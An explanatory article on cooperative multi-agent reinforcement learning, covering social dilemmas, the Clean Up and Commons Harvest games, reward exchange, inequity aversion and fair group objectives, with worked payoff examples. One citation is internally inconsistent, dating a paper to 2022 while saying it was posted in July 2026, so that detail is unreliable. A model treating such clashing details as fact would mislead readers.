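# Cooperative learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: balancing group welfare, individual costs and members' needs

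## The problem: what helps the group can cost the member

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called its reward, after each step. Its policy gives the probability of each action for anything it might observe. Training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

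Cooperative learning is the branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning concerned with training agents to serve their group. If all the agents have the same goal, they mostly need to coordinate. If their goals only partly agree, a policy that is good for the group may leave the agent that follows it worse off, and an agent that learns from its own reward will tend to abandon that policy.

### The model

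Researchers usually describe such a group as a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, each agent sees part of that state, and all of them act at once. The current state and the joint action fix the probabilities of the next state ("Markov" means that earlier history adds nothing), and each agent i receives its own reward rᵢ. The quantity an agent learns to maximise is its return, the expected total of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

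Rᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much a future shortage counts against an apple now. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Each agent's return depends on every agent's policy. The simplest training method ignores this. Each agent, called an independent learner, runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Since the others are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing.

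Rewards can be shared, opposed or mixed. When agents share one reward, their interests don't conflict, but an agent may not be able to tell which of its actions earned the reward, and may idle while others earn it. When rewards are opposed, as in chess, the returns add up to zero, so the group has nothing to gain. In mixed-motive games, interests partly agree and partly conflict, so cooperation is worthwhile but hard to achieve. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) collects games for testing agents alongside unfamiliar ones, and most of these games are mixed-motive.

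### Three quantities

In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling*, Yang (2024) describes the task as balancing group utilities and system costs while meeting the needs of the group's members. Some of these are easier to measure than others.

Group utility is the easiest. Most work uses utilitarian welfare, the plain sum of all members' returns:

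U = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The sum does not register who gets what. Ten units for one member and none for another count the same as five each.

System cost is what the group spends on effort, incentives, monitoring, punishment and communication to obtain cooperation. Sometimes the agents' rewards already include it. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) let agents fine one another in a game where an apple was worth 1. Each fine took 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. Apples and fines were the only sources of reward, so the difference between apples eaten and total return is what the group lost to punishment. In one of their experiments, it was very large. Other costs, such as computing time or a supervisor's hours, never enter the rewards and need to be counted separately. Costs already included in the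 returns should not be subtracted again.

Members' needs are the hardest to measure, because a return measures only what the designer chose to reward. Yang points out that even when all members receive the same team reward, they can benefit very differently depending on their contributions and values, so Yang's model gives each agent weights on several needs. A cruder approach is to set a minimum for each member and count how many fall below it. If the members are people, researchers can also ask them about their needs.

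### Four members and a common fund

A small example shows how the three come apart. Four members hold 1 unit each. Each may put its unit into a common fund or keep it. The fund doubles whatever comes in and pays it out in equal shares, to contributors and non-contributors alike. If cᵢ is 1 for a member that contributes and 0 for one that does not, member i ends with

1 − cᵢ + (2/4)(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

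| Members contributing | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Each contributed unit returns half a unit to each of the four members, including the contributor. Whatever the others do, contributing lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and raises the group total by 1, so a member does better by keeping its unit. If all four keep their units, they end with 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have had if all had contributed.

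Enlarging the group makes this worse. With eight members and the same doubling, a contributor recovers a quarter of its unit.

Full contribution is worth 4 units more than none, so a monitoring scheme that secures it is worthwhile if it uses 3 units but not if it uses 5. Members' needs also matter. If each member needs 1.75 units and there is a single free-rider, three of the four members fall short even though the group total is 7, close to the maximum.

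### Social dilemmas

The general form of this trap is a social dilemma. For two players who each either cooperate or defect, four payoffs describe it: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for a player who cooperates with a defector, and T for the defector in that pair. (R without a subscript is this payoff and not a return.) Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these conditions:

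- R > P: both cooperating beats both defecting.
- R > S: both cooperating beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: both cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

When T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, an incentive called greed. When P > S, a player who expects the other to defect loses less by defecting too, an incentive called fear. The three classic games differ in which of these incentives they contain.

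| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

Members also have both motives in the common fund. If the other three members contribute, a member gets 2.5 by keeping its unit and 2 by giving it. If the other three free-ride, it gets 1 by keeping its unit and 0.5 by giving it.

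Cooperating in a fishery or a warehouse is a way of behaving over weeks that comes in degrees and has to be learned, whereas in a payoff table it is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore classify policies as cooperating or defecting. They measure a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. Pairs of policies then play full episodes against each other, and their average returns give the payoffs R, P, S and T. If these satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

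For larger groups, Hughes and colleagues replaced the four payoffs with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show the average returns of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. In a social dilemma, each player's return must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than the return from cooperating while the others defect. The dilemma involves fear if defectors get a higher return than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed if they get a higher return when many do.

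A game that looks like a social dilemma may not be one, so this needs testing. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines a game in which five players choose between red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, and green ones, worth 2 in total, split among all five. Although these payoffs resemble a textbook dilemma, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so over an episode even a selfish agent does better by eating green. The group's total reward was highest with one defector present, which rules the game out as a social dilemma under the paper's definition.

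### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two games that do pass the test have become standard, each representing a type of dilemma, and researchers have tried most of the field's methods on one or the other. In a public goods dilemma, a member has to give something up to provide a good that everyone shares, so each member is tempted to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the good without contributing. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists and members are tempted to take too much of it, which leads to the tragedy of the commons if everyone does so.

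Clean Up is a public goods dilemma that Hughes and colleagues introduced with five players; the current version has seven. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and pollution builds up steadily. In the original game, growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river, and episodes begin past that limit, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Players can only clean waste within a short distance, so whoever cleans has to leave the orchard and forgo apples while the others collect them. In the version that Willis and colleagues tested, at least two agents had to clean at the same time to reduce pollution.

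Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma. Apples are again worth 1, and an eaten apple may grow back, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain nearby. In the rules that Agapiou and colleagues give, the chance per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby (an average wait of 40 steps), 0.005 with two (200 steps), 0.001 with one (1,000 steps), and zero with none, so a patch picked bare never regrows. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent that shares the map has a reason to take it earlier, because another agent may take it first.

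Players also have different reasons to defect in the two games, although the evidence on Commons Harvest is mixed. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, drew Schelling diagrams for both. In Clean Up they found greed, meaning that an agent did better by staying in the orchard once enough others were cleaning. In the open version of Commons Harvest they found fear, because a single defector severely harmed everyone else, even though an agent whose partners all showed restraint did best by showing restraint too. Willis and colleagues found instead that an agent in Commons Harvest always did better by defecting, however many others cooperated. Each team used its own version of the map and its own trained policies to represent "cooperate" and "defect", so a Schelling diagram reflects those policies as much as the game.

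### What independent learners did

In the first experiments with deep learning in such games, Leibo and colleagues studied how self-interested learners behave without outside intervention. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the return from each possible action, on two games they had designed.

In Gathering, two players collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no reward, so the only benefit is being able to collect apples alone until the rival returns. The researchers varied how fast the apples came back and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained each pair for 40 million steps. The agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In most of the settings that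 qualified as dilemmas, the measured payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and a capture gives a larger reward when both are close by. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger, or when a partner could be farther away and still count as present. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

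Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, a finding that a payoff table could not have produced. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the harder skill being aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival takes more learning than picking apples, and cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes more learning than hunting alone. So more capable learners are not generally more cooperative. More patient agents, which gave more weight to the future, defected more readily in both games. This makes sense in Gathering, since the reward for removing a rival comes later.

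Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, moved to a larger group. They put twelve independent Q-learners on a map with an early form of the Commons Harvest rules. Each agent also had a beam that took another agent out of play for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either. Since no individual's return shows how the group is faring, they defined four measures, which later work has largely kept. For N agents and an episode of T steps, with Rᵢ here the undiscounted sum of agent i's rewards:

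- Efficiency is the total reward per step, (R₁ + … + R_N) / T. It is utilitarian welfare spread over the length of the episode.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. It equals 1 when all returns are the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. It falls when the apples run out early.
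- Peace is the average number of agents in play, and so not serving a time-out, at each step.

None of these is enough on its own. In the common fund, equality is 1 both when all four contribute and when nobody does, and it falls only to 0.89 when three contribute and one free-rides.

An agent training alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. When the twelve agents trained together, they were clumsy for about the first 900 episodes, the apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. Then they became good at harvesting. At the worst point, they stripped the map by about step 500 and collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random, which left every agent worse off despite its greater skill.

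From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their starting levels, while peace declined because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the beam. Some agents were always in time-out, so fewer were harvesting at once and the apples had time to grow back. When the team disabled the beam, the agents exhausted the apples far more often.

This is a success in terms of efficiency, but it is an odd sort of cooperation. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to shoot. The average return would have been highest if seven of them had not fired. In a variant where only one agent had a beam, that agent took over a small territory, harvested it carefully and out-earned the other eleven, who generally ruined the rest of the map. Inequality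 rose on maps with walled regions and a single entrance. Where one region was also richer than the others, the first agent to learn how to keep rivals out stayed ahead of the rest.

### The same incentives with newer agents

Better learning algorithms have not removed the problem. Guo and colleagues trained independent agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used successor to these early methods. With individual rewards, the agents reached a mean return of 0 in Clean Up and 67 in open Commons Harvest. The same algorithm reached 970 and 420, respectively, with one common reward.

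The zero in Clean Up probably overstates the role of selfishness. An agent sees no benefit from cleaning until it has cleaned for many steps in a row, so it may never learn that cleaning works. Willis and colleagues also started from agents that already knew how to clean. In a recorded episode, three of the seven cleaned at the beginning, left for the orchard once apples appeared, and returned only after growth had stopped, so they provided some of the public good, but late.

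In Commons Harvest, the same team added players one at a time. Groups of two to four sustained the apple supply in all five training runs, but it collapsed in groups of five to seven. The team explains that, as with the common fund, the harvester keeps the whole apple while everyone shares the loss of regrowth, so each agent's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows.

Language models face the same conflict between individual and group interests. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in variants of both games with hidden rules. Five copies of a model played five trials on the same map. They could not talk to each other, and each saw only its own score, but each kept notes between trials. The comparison with the earlier learners is loose because these agents adapt through their notes rather than further training,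 and each model played only three configurations of each game.

In Clean Up, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, for nearly every model. In Commons Harvest, no team kept the orchard alive to the end of a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest by waiting for regrowth, but from the third trial on, almost all of its agents had decided that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

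In a further test, five different models each controlled one player. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river after two of the others had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude's return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

### Five answers

Researchers have tried five approaches to this problem. The first makes each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards, so that a free-rider loses some reward when it harms them. The second trains all the agents on a single group objective, chosen to promote fairness as well as high total reward. The third models what each member needs before settling what the group should do. The fourth leaves agents self-interested but changes the rules around them, using payments, contracts or sanctions to make cooperation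 the better choice for each agent. In the fifth, agents learn to respond to one another's learning, so that exploiting a partner now makes that partner less cooperative later.

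## Giving each agent a stake in the others' rewards

Sharing all rewards equally removes the conflict between agents, because they all receive the group average and so have the same goal. It can also work very well, as Guo and colleagues found in Clean Up. It is harder to determine how large each agent's stake in the others' rewards has to be. Agents with a larger stake have less reason to look after themselves and may also learn less well.

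### How much is enough

The simplest scheme is reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its own return, the self-interest share, and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. They do the same, so agent i ends with

Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' returns)

At s = 1, agents exchange no reward, and at s = 1/n, each agent receives the group average, which is a full team reward. The exchange only redistributes reward, so it doesn't change the group total for any given behaviour.

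In the common fund with four members, a member that contributes its unit loses 0.5 and raises the payoff of each of the other three by 0.5. Under reward exchange it bears only a share s of its own loss, and it collects (1 − s)/3 of each of the three gains:

change from contributing = −0.5s + 3 × 0.5 × (1 − s)/3 = 0.5 − s

A member therefore does better by contributing whenever s is below 0.5, whatever the other members do. The same threshold can be stated using the altruism weight a, which is how much an agent counts another's payoff relative to its own. Here a = (1 − s)/(3s), which equals 1/3 at s = 0.5, so a member contributes if it counts each other member's payoff at more than a third of its own.

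A Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1 works the same way. Defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other player's reward by 3, whether the other cooperates or defects. Cooperating becomes the better choice when s × 1 is less than (1 − s) × 3, which means s is below 3/4. The altruism weight at s = 3/4 is again 1/3.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this threshold the self-interest level, s*. It is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperating is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves s* unchanged, so s* is also 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the earlier table of classic games, where every payoff is lower by 1. For the Chicken and Stag Hunt games in that table, s* is 2/3.

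Larger groups usually need more sharing. With eight members and the same doubling, the common fund has an s* of 0.25 and a threshold altruism weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. As the group grows further, s* falls towards zero but the altruism weight levels off at 0.5. A member of a very large group has to give away almost everything it earns because it shares with so many others, but it never has to weight any one member's reward at more than half its own.

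It also matters who receives the shares. Willis, Du and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally between the other two players. In the other, it all goes to the next player in a circle. If all players share equally with each other, s* is 3/5 in both games. In the circle, however, only one other player affects each player's payoff, and if each player shares only with that one, each can keep 3/4.

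### What selfishness costs and what prevents it

An older, related measure is the selfishness level, which Apt and Schäfer (2011) define in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add a fraction f of the group's total payoff to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest f at which some best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. For a common fund with multiplier c, it is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), which gives 0.5 in the four-member example. Each player then counts its own payoff 1 + f times and each other player's f times, so the altruism weight is f/(1 + f), or 1/3, as before.

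The price of anarchy is the best possible group total divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the common fund it is 2 with either four members (8/4) or eight (16/8), even though it is harder to get eight to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it falls from 3 to 2 when every payoff rises by 1, even though the temptation to defect stays the same. The price of anarchy therefore measures the damage that selfishness does, while the self-interest level measures how large a stake in each other's rewards the agents need to prevent it.

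Agents can also work out the mixture of rewards themselves. In *D3C* (Gemp and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2020), each agent adjusts how much of the others' reward it takes on, aiming to lower an estimated upper bound on the price of anarchy. This improved results for individual agents and for the group in several dilemmas, including a road network in which selfish route choices slow everyone down. Willis, Du and colleagues object that D3C trades off reducing the group's losses against keeping reward transfers small, so it may stop short of the best group outcome.

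For some games, no finite selfishness level is enough. Apt and Schäfer show this for a tragedy of the commons in which players choose how much to take from a continuous range. The level depends on a player's gain from deviating divided by the group's loss. Close to the group's optimum, a player who takes slightly more gains a little but reduces the group's welfare by far less, so the ratio has no upper limit. Even so, a large stake brings such players close to the optimum.

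### Measuring the threshold in learned games

Clean Up and Commons Harvest have no payoff table from which to calculate s*, so Willis and colleagues estimated it in their 2025 study by training agents. They took the groups of seven selfish agents that they had built up one player at a time, introduced reward exchange and lowered s in stages. They trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes at each stage and carried out five separate runs. Starting from selfish policies made the test demanding because the agents had to unlearn selfish behavior. The estimate of s* was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

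| s | Altruism weight a | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

This puts s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The agents had to give away roughly 70% of their reward, but this was split among six co-players, so each agent valued a co-player's apple at between a third and a half of its own. In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubled as s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and at 0.33 some runs recovered while others did not. The total in Clean Up rose more gradually.

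Reward exchange fixed the incentives but left a coordination problem. Even at their best, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than one agent had collected alone. Willis and colleagues point out that under a full team reward, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stood idle in an empty corner.

In Externality Mushrooms, the game that only looks like a social dilemma, lowering s slightly reduced the total reward, probably because sharing rewards made the best strategy harder to learn. Adding a shared reward as a precaution may therefore leave the group worse off.

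As a check, the same researchers trained new agents without gradually lowering s, starting from policies that had only played alone. These agents did not learn to cooperate without exchange. They learned to cooperate both at s* and with a full team reward, and did so more slowly at an s slightly above s*. In both games, the highest total came at s* rather than with the full team reward. The evidence for this ranking is modest, since there were only five runs and the totals just below s* in the table are statistically no worse, but there is a good reason to expect it.

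### Lazy agents

The reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a reward. With a full team reward and seven agents, each agent gets a seventh of every apple, no matter who ate it, so most of the variation in its reward comes from the other six agents' actions. At s = 0.29, an agent gets 0.29 for an apple it eats and about 0.12 for one another agent eats, which makes the effect of its own actions easier to detect.

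Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, studied agents trained on a single joint reward and named one result the "lazy agent" problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent that tries new actions tends to get in its way. This lowers the shared reward, so training teaches the second agent to stay inactive. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, add that the problem gets worse when agents see only part of the environment, because they know less about what their partners did to earn the reward.

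Sunehag and colleagues trained a network that splits the team's estimated value into a part for each agent. This helps when the agents are one team. But agents with different owners may have no common reward to split, and Hughes and colleagues note that privacy alone could make the group's total unavailable.

### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion gives agents a stake in how their reward compares with the others'. Economists use the model, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, to explain how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments. With an envy weight e and a guilt weight g, agent i's modified reward is

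uᵢ = rᵢ − e/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The envy term is a penalty for earning less than others, and the guilt term is a penalty for earning more. (The names are shorthand, and nothing in the formula requires the agent to feel anything.)

Suppose three members of the common fund contribute and the fourth keeps its unit. The fourth gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5 each, so it is ahead of each of them by 1 and its guilt penalty equals the guilt weight, g. It would have got 2 by contributing, so free-riding gains it 0.5. A guilt weight of 0.5 cancels that gain, and a higher weight makes contributing the better choice.

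This protection weakens as others defect. If only one other member contributes, the guilt weight has to be above 1.5. If nobody else does, no guilt weight is enough, because a member that keeps its unit then earns no more than the others. Guilt therefore makes full cooperation stable but leaves general free-riding as stable as before.

Envy on its own discourages contributing. A lone contributor ends with 0.5 while the other three have 1.5 each, so it incurs an envy penalty of e on top of the 0.5 it gave up. It can avoid that penalty only by free-riding too, unless it can lower the others' rewards.

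The fines in Hughes and colleagues' games provide such a way. In a game that runs over many steps, agents earn at different moments, so the team compared running scores instead of single rewards. At each step an agent's score fades a little and its latest reward is added. Their strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. (The second figure looks tiny next to the 0.5 above, but it applies to an accumulated score, again and again, at every step.)

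In Clean Up, guilt helped agents cooperate, but envy did not. In groups of five agents with guilt, two came to clean large amounts of waste regularly. An agent that is ahead of the others can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, since this grows apples for them. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine others, which does little to make cleaning more attractive.

In Commons Harvest, by contrast, envy helped more than guilt, which helped only slightly. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing because it fined the agents that overharvested, although the fines used up a great deal of reward.

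The penalties had to be well timed to work. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up, its benefit disappeared, and in Commons Harvest the envy penalty had to coincide with the overharvesting. An agent that stays in the orchard sees no bad result until the apples stop growing much later, when it is hard to learn what went wrong. The guilt penalty gives the agent an earlier signal, while it is still pulling ahead of the others.

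Guilt worked in Clean Up only when most of the group had it, because a few guilty agents in a mostly selfish group do the cleaning while the others exploit them. The common fund has the same weakness.

A newer comparison is less favourable to both penalties. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that with a strong guilt weight, agents in Clean Up stopped eating apples altogether. They attribute this to the running score, which counts only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In their seven-agent Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fined each other, and the total return was −1,935. The method's results evidently depend a lot on its weights and on the details of the game. Equalising rewards is in any case a doubtful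 aim when members have unequal needs.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how people divide resources between themselves and others by an angle, called social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents such an angle as a target. With r̄ as the average reward of the others, the angle that agent i observes is

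θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

and its modified reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets the strength of the penalty. An agent with a target of 0° aims to have all the reward, one with 45° aims for the same as the others' average, and one with 90° aims for the others to have everything.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version, rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ, with θ now fixed for each agent. This is equivalent to reward exchange, with tan θ equal to (1 − s)/s. The threshold for the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to about 18° and the one for the four-member fund to 45°. Willis and colleagues' estimates for the seven-agent games correspond to roughly 63° to 67° in Commons Harvest and 67° to 72° in Clean Up. Because r̄ is the average of the other agents' rewards, an agent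 at 45° in a group of seven gives each of the others only a sixth of the weight it gives itself.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. All agents had the same target in some populations, while in others the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. The agents played Cleanup and a version of Commons Harvest with separate apple patches. The table gives total return, with equality in brackets (1 means all agents earned the same).

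| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The all-altruist populations produced a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Even if every agent aims for the others to have the reward, some agents still have to collect it. Most of the agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating, which went against their own targets. McKee and colleagues treat this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. Populations with mixed targets and a mean of 75° avoided the problem, and in Cleanup they did far better than any other group.

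McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of targets, but their experiment can't quite establish this, because they didn't train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°. They compared mixed and uniform populations only at a mean of 45°, where mixing made little difference. They found some evidence in the harvesting game that a wider spread of targets raised the median return when the mean was high, but no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. An equally good explanation of the Cleanup results is that 75° is a better target than 45° or 90°, which would fit the thresholds above.

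Altruistic targets also leave agents open to exploitation. Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alongside partners with fixed and varied orientations. The partners cooperated or defected regardless of what the selfish agent did, and it learned to defect against all of them.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Altruism raises the total and can leave one agent doing all the work. Inequity aversion evens out rewards and can leave everyone poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper posted in July 2026, put both into one formula. For two agents, with s again the weight on an agent's own return, it is

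u = (s R₁^ρ + (1 − s) R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is ordinary reward exchange. Lower values of ρ give more weight to whichever agent has less, and as ρ goes to minus infinity only the poorer agent's return counts. For example, with s = 0.5 and ρ = 1, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. At ρ = 0.5 the unequal pair is worth only 4, while the equal pair is still worth 5. The formula uses agents' future returns, so it avoids the backward-looking comparison that caused problems for inequity aversion.

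Wei and colleagues tested their method, Altruistic and Fairness Preference, with two agents. In a hard version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion and none with selfish or fully shared rewards, where one agent cleaned and the other ate. Total reward per step was 0.31 with their method, 0.18 with the shared reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion. In the harvesting game, agents trained with their method reached 0.72 and the shared-reward agents 0.58, but the researchers trained each method there with only one random seed.

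When the two settings were varied separately in Cleanup, less selfishness led to more cleaning, and a lower ρ spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly without increasing the amount of cleaning. Making the agents almost entirely selfless ruined the equality. The best setting was s = 0.3, which weights a partner's return more than twice as heavily as the agent's own, whereas the shared reward weights both equally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger altruism and not from the new formula. The test also used only two agents, so it doesn't show what would happen with seven.

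*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its utility uses the logarithms of payoffs, so doubling a poor agent's payoff counts as much as doubling a rich one's. The paper derives the conditions under which this secures cooperation in the classic dilemmas. It likewise warns that uncalibrated altruism can conflict with fairness.

### Who does the cleaning

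Mohamed and colleagues show that a high group total can hide large inequalities between agents. The most productive of their five-agent Clean Up groups used agents that each added the others' average reward to their own. These groups collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

Every method so far assumes that agents can see one another's rewards. The same study drops this assumption. A driver can see another car get stuck, but not how much the delay matters to the person inside. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model that predicts its own reward from what it saw and did. The agent then applied the model to what it saw the others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In Clean Up, this worked about as well as access to the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, it beat plain selfish learning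 but did much worse than access to the true rewards, partly because the large fines dominated what the model learned.

The fairest result in Clean Up came from combining these estimates with inequity aversion and a forecast of what each agent would earn next. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and their total was only 12% below that of the most productive group. But when agents could see only the area around them, they forecast the others' earnings poorly and cooperation collapsed.

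### Why a self-interested owner might agree

All of this seems to assume a designer who controls every agent. An owner who cares only about their own agent's earnings has no reason to build guilt or altruism into that agent, since it would then give up real reward to improve a number that exists only in its training. Willis, Du and colleagues raise this strong objection to built-in preferences.

They reply that reward exchange can be an agreement between selfish parties to hand over part of what they earn, and need not be a preference. In the common fund, four members who agree to keep just under half of their payoffs will all contribute. Each then gives as much as it receives and ends with 2 units instead of 1.

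A real transfer also gives a share of the rewards to an agent whose work earns none directly. After training with reward exchange in Clean Up, one of Willis and colleagues' seven agents cleaned full-time and ate no apples. If the exchange happens only during training, that agent's owner gets nothing. If the agents actually hand over apples at s = 0.25, the cleaner receives 12.5% of the harvest and the six others average 14.6% each.

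The agreement has to be binding, and it requires a currency that all members value equally. Getting everyone to sign is also hard. If three members of the common fund sign and the fourth refuses, the three still do best by contributing and get 1.5 each, while the fourth gets 2.5. Every member would like to be the one that stays out, so the agreement should take effect only if all four sign. Even then, the three have a reason to go ahead without the fourth, because 1.5 is better than the 1 they would each get without an agreement. Willis, Du and colleagues find a similar limit in Chicken, where a player that expects the other to give way has no reason to offer it anything.

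An agreement that secures cooperation may divide the rewards in a way that someone finds unfair. Willis, Du and colleagues show that in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs are about three times the other's, transfers that resolve the dilemma can leave both players with the same amount. The player who brought in most of the reward could reasonably ask for more.

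## Optimising a fair objective for the whole group

The methods so far change each agent's reward and leave the division of the results to whatever the agents then learn. A designer can instead define a good outcome for the group and train every agent on that objective. A designer who leaves the objective open is still making a choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a designer who asks only that the agents reach an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players earn 2 in total if both defect and 6 if both cooperate, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so this designer has implicitly chosen the worse outcome.

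Maximising the sum of returns, the usual objective, can place the whole burden of cooperation on one member. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* compares this to a healthy person giving a kidney to a stranger. The stranger gains more than the donor loses, so a strict maximiser of the sum might conclude that the donor must give the kidney. In Clean Up, an agent that spends the whole episode cleaning the river is in the donor's position.

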